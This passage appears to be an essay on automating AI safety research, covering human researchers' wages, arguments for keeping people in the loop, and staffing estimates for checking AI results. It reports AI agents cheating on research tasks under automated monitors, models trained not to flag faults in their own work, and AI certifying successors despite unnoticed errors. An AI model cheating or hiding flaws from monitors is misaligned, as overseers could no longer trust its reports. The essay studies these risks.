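If they are right, AI may automate capability research before safety research. People would stay useful in safety research for longer, but it could fall further behind capability research while they do the work that AI can't.

### What would happen to jobs and pay?

People can still be useful when AI is better at every task, as long as computing power is scarce. Suppose AI can use a day of a lab's computing power to either run 100 experiments or check 20 results, while a person can either run one experiment or check four results in a day. If AI checks four results, it uses a fifth of the day's computing power and can run only 80 experiments. If the person checks them instead, AI can run all 100. She therefore adds 20 experiments a day, although she could have run only one herself.

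Economists call this comparative advantage. It gives her useful work, but it doesn't guarantee good pay, because the lab could buy more computing power instead. The most it would pay her per day is

w = p × h / a

where p is the price of a day of AI work, h the number of results she can check in a day and a the number AI can check. If a day of AI work costs $2,000, her limit is $400. If the price falls to $100, the limit is $20.

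Computing power seems to be scarce now. When OpenAI restricted work on its newest model in August, other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed in the training work it studied. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, but OpenAI researchers' use of agents has recently grown much faster. If growth in use slowed while chip production kept rising, computing would become cheaper, and the wages of people competing with it would fall.

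If AI can do all but one step of the research, people who can do the remaining step become more valuable. Suppose a project takes nine days of coding and experiments, plus one day of judging what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the nine days' work almost instantly and at little cost, a researcher can finish a project every day instead of every ten days, so employers may be willing to pay much more for her time.

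The number of jobs depends on how much more research funders want. Suppose one researcher using AI can finish as many projects as ten researchers used to in the same time. Funders would then need three researchers for three times as many projects, and thirty for thirty times as many.

The last step that still needs humans can change as AI improves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic now also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

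If AI can do a researcher's whole job just as well, and computing is plentiful, pay falls towards the cost of the AI. If that cost is $4 an hour, as in the study by Chen and colleagues, a person who does the same work per hour could earn about $6,800 a year for 1,700 hours' work. Someone ten times as productive could earn up to $40 an hour. Few people would stay in research for $6,800 a year if any other job paid better, so the research jobs could disappear even if nobody were dismissed.

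These effects can occur at the same time in different parts of research. AI is already close to running experiments on a measurable fault alone, but not to choosing the problem. Displaced software developers are therefore in a poor position, because agents are best at the research tasks closest to these developers' skills. The employers MATS interviewed expect people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable. If employers stop hiring beginners to run experiments, though, they will need another way to teach the judgement that senior researchers have usually gained by doing that work.

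### Should people stay in the work when AI can do it?

One reason to keep people involved is that AI research can be convincing and wrong even when the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI can also make mistakes a person wouldn't think to look for. In their example, an agent building a test for scheming names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

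Errors are also more likely to coincide when copies of one model do all the research. Suppose a developer relies on three tests, and each has a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that would hide a dangerous model. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three tests fail is 0.1 per cent. If the same agent designed all three, so that any flaw in one is in the others too, the chance is 10 per cent. People with different training or another company's AI could reduce this risk, though people also share assumptions and copy one another's methods.

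People outside an AI company can challenge conclusions that its own staff or systems have reason to accept. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's survey of its own staff was too weak to show much about the level of risk, and that the report had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before AI could do all of that research.

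People also have a role because they can be held accountable. Someone who knowingly signs a false safety assessment can lose her job or face prosecution, and an AI can't. That risk gives others a reason to trust her signature, but only if she has the time and knowledge to understand what she is signing.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks AI should eventually take over alignment research because people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In 2023, when he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, they set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Leike doesn't think people are ready to align systems smarter than themselves. He considers it much easier to build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they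 trust to do it more than they trust themselves. That AI could then work on aligning the smarter systems.

Joe Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research fears that people will be "left in the dust" if AI improves itself while humans still do the safety research. Their argument holds even if AI does this research imperfectly, as long as it does better than slow human research while capabilities advance quickly.

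Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that current models justify such trust. In Transformer, he argues that a model's good behaviour as a chatbot is very little evidence of how it will behave when it is more capable and works more independently. He also thinks models are better at saying what sounds right than what is right. Greenblatt shares part of this concern, since training can reward a model for not pointing out faults in its own work.

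The two sides are closer than they appear. Bowkis and colleagues want better ways to train AI on tasks people can't judge well, but they don't conclude that people must do the research forever. Without better training, they worry that each generation of AI could certify the next on the basis of unnoticed errors. If each of ten certifications had an independent 5 per cent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

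Human checks can lower that risk only while people still understand the work. Reviewers often miss machine errors even in familiar tasks, as the experiments with radiologists showed, and future alignment research may rest on arguments that nobody can follow. So human checking is most useful early on, when people can still find out which kinds of research AI gets wrong and a mistaken safety assessment is less likely to be catastrophic.

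### How many people would checking need?

The number depends mainly on what share of AI's results people check. In full-time equivalents, it is

C = R × s × h / 1,700

where R is the number of results a year, s the share that people check, h the hours per check and 1,700 the hours in a working year. Kirgis and colleagues found that grading a paper in depth took an expert days. At three eight-hour days per result, checking all 1,601 methods from the study by Chen and colleagues would keep about 23 people busy for a year. Checking only the best method for each of the ten faults would take one person six weeks.

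This table assumes that AI agents carry out 1,000 studies of that size every year.

| What people check | Hours per study | People needed for 1,000 studies a year |
|---|---|---|
| The ten best methods | 240 | about 140 |
| The ten best and one in twenty of the others | about 2,150 | about 1,260 |
| Every method | about 38,400 | about 22,600 |

The middle row would need slightly more people than McAleese counted in the whole field. Random checks of rejected methods can show how often agents cheat and whether the automated monitors notice. Even the last row would employ far less than one per cent of the American labour force. To employ one per cent, or 1.7 million people, AI would have to produce about 120 million results a year that each warranted three days of human attention.

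AI could produce that many, since agents can multiply much faster than people can learn to review their work. But employers would then have a strong reason to check a smaller share of the work or let AI do more of the checking. Chen and colleagues already used an automated monitor to scan all 1,601 attempts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each suspicious attempt in full.

Checking is also a poor source of jobs for beginners. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues could tell that a tidy experiment didn't support its conclusion because they had spent months on the same questions. Someone with less training could rerun the code and compare the numbers, but agents did the engineering in that study without help.
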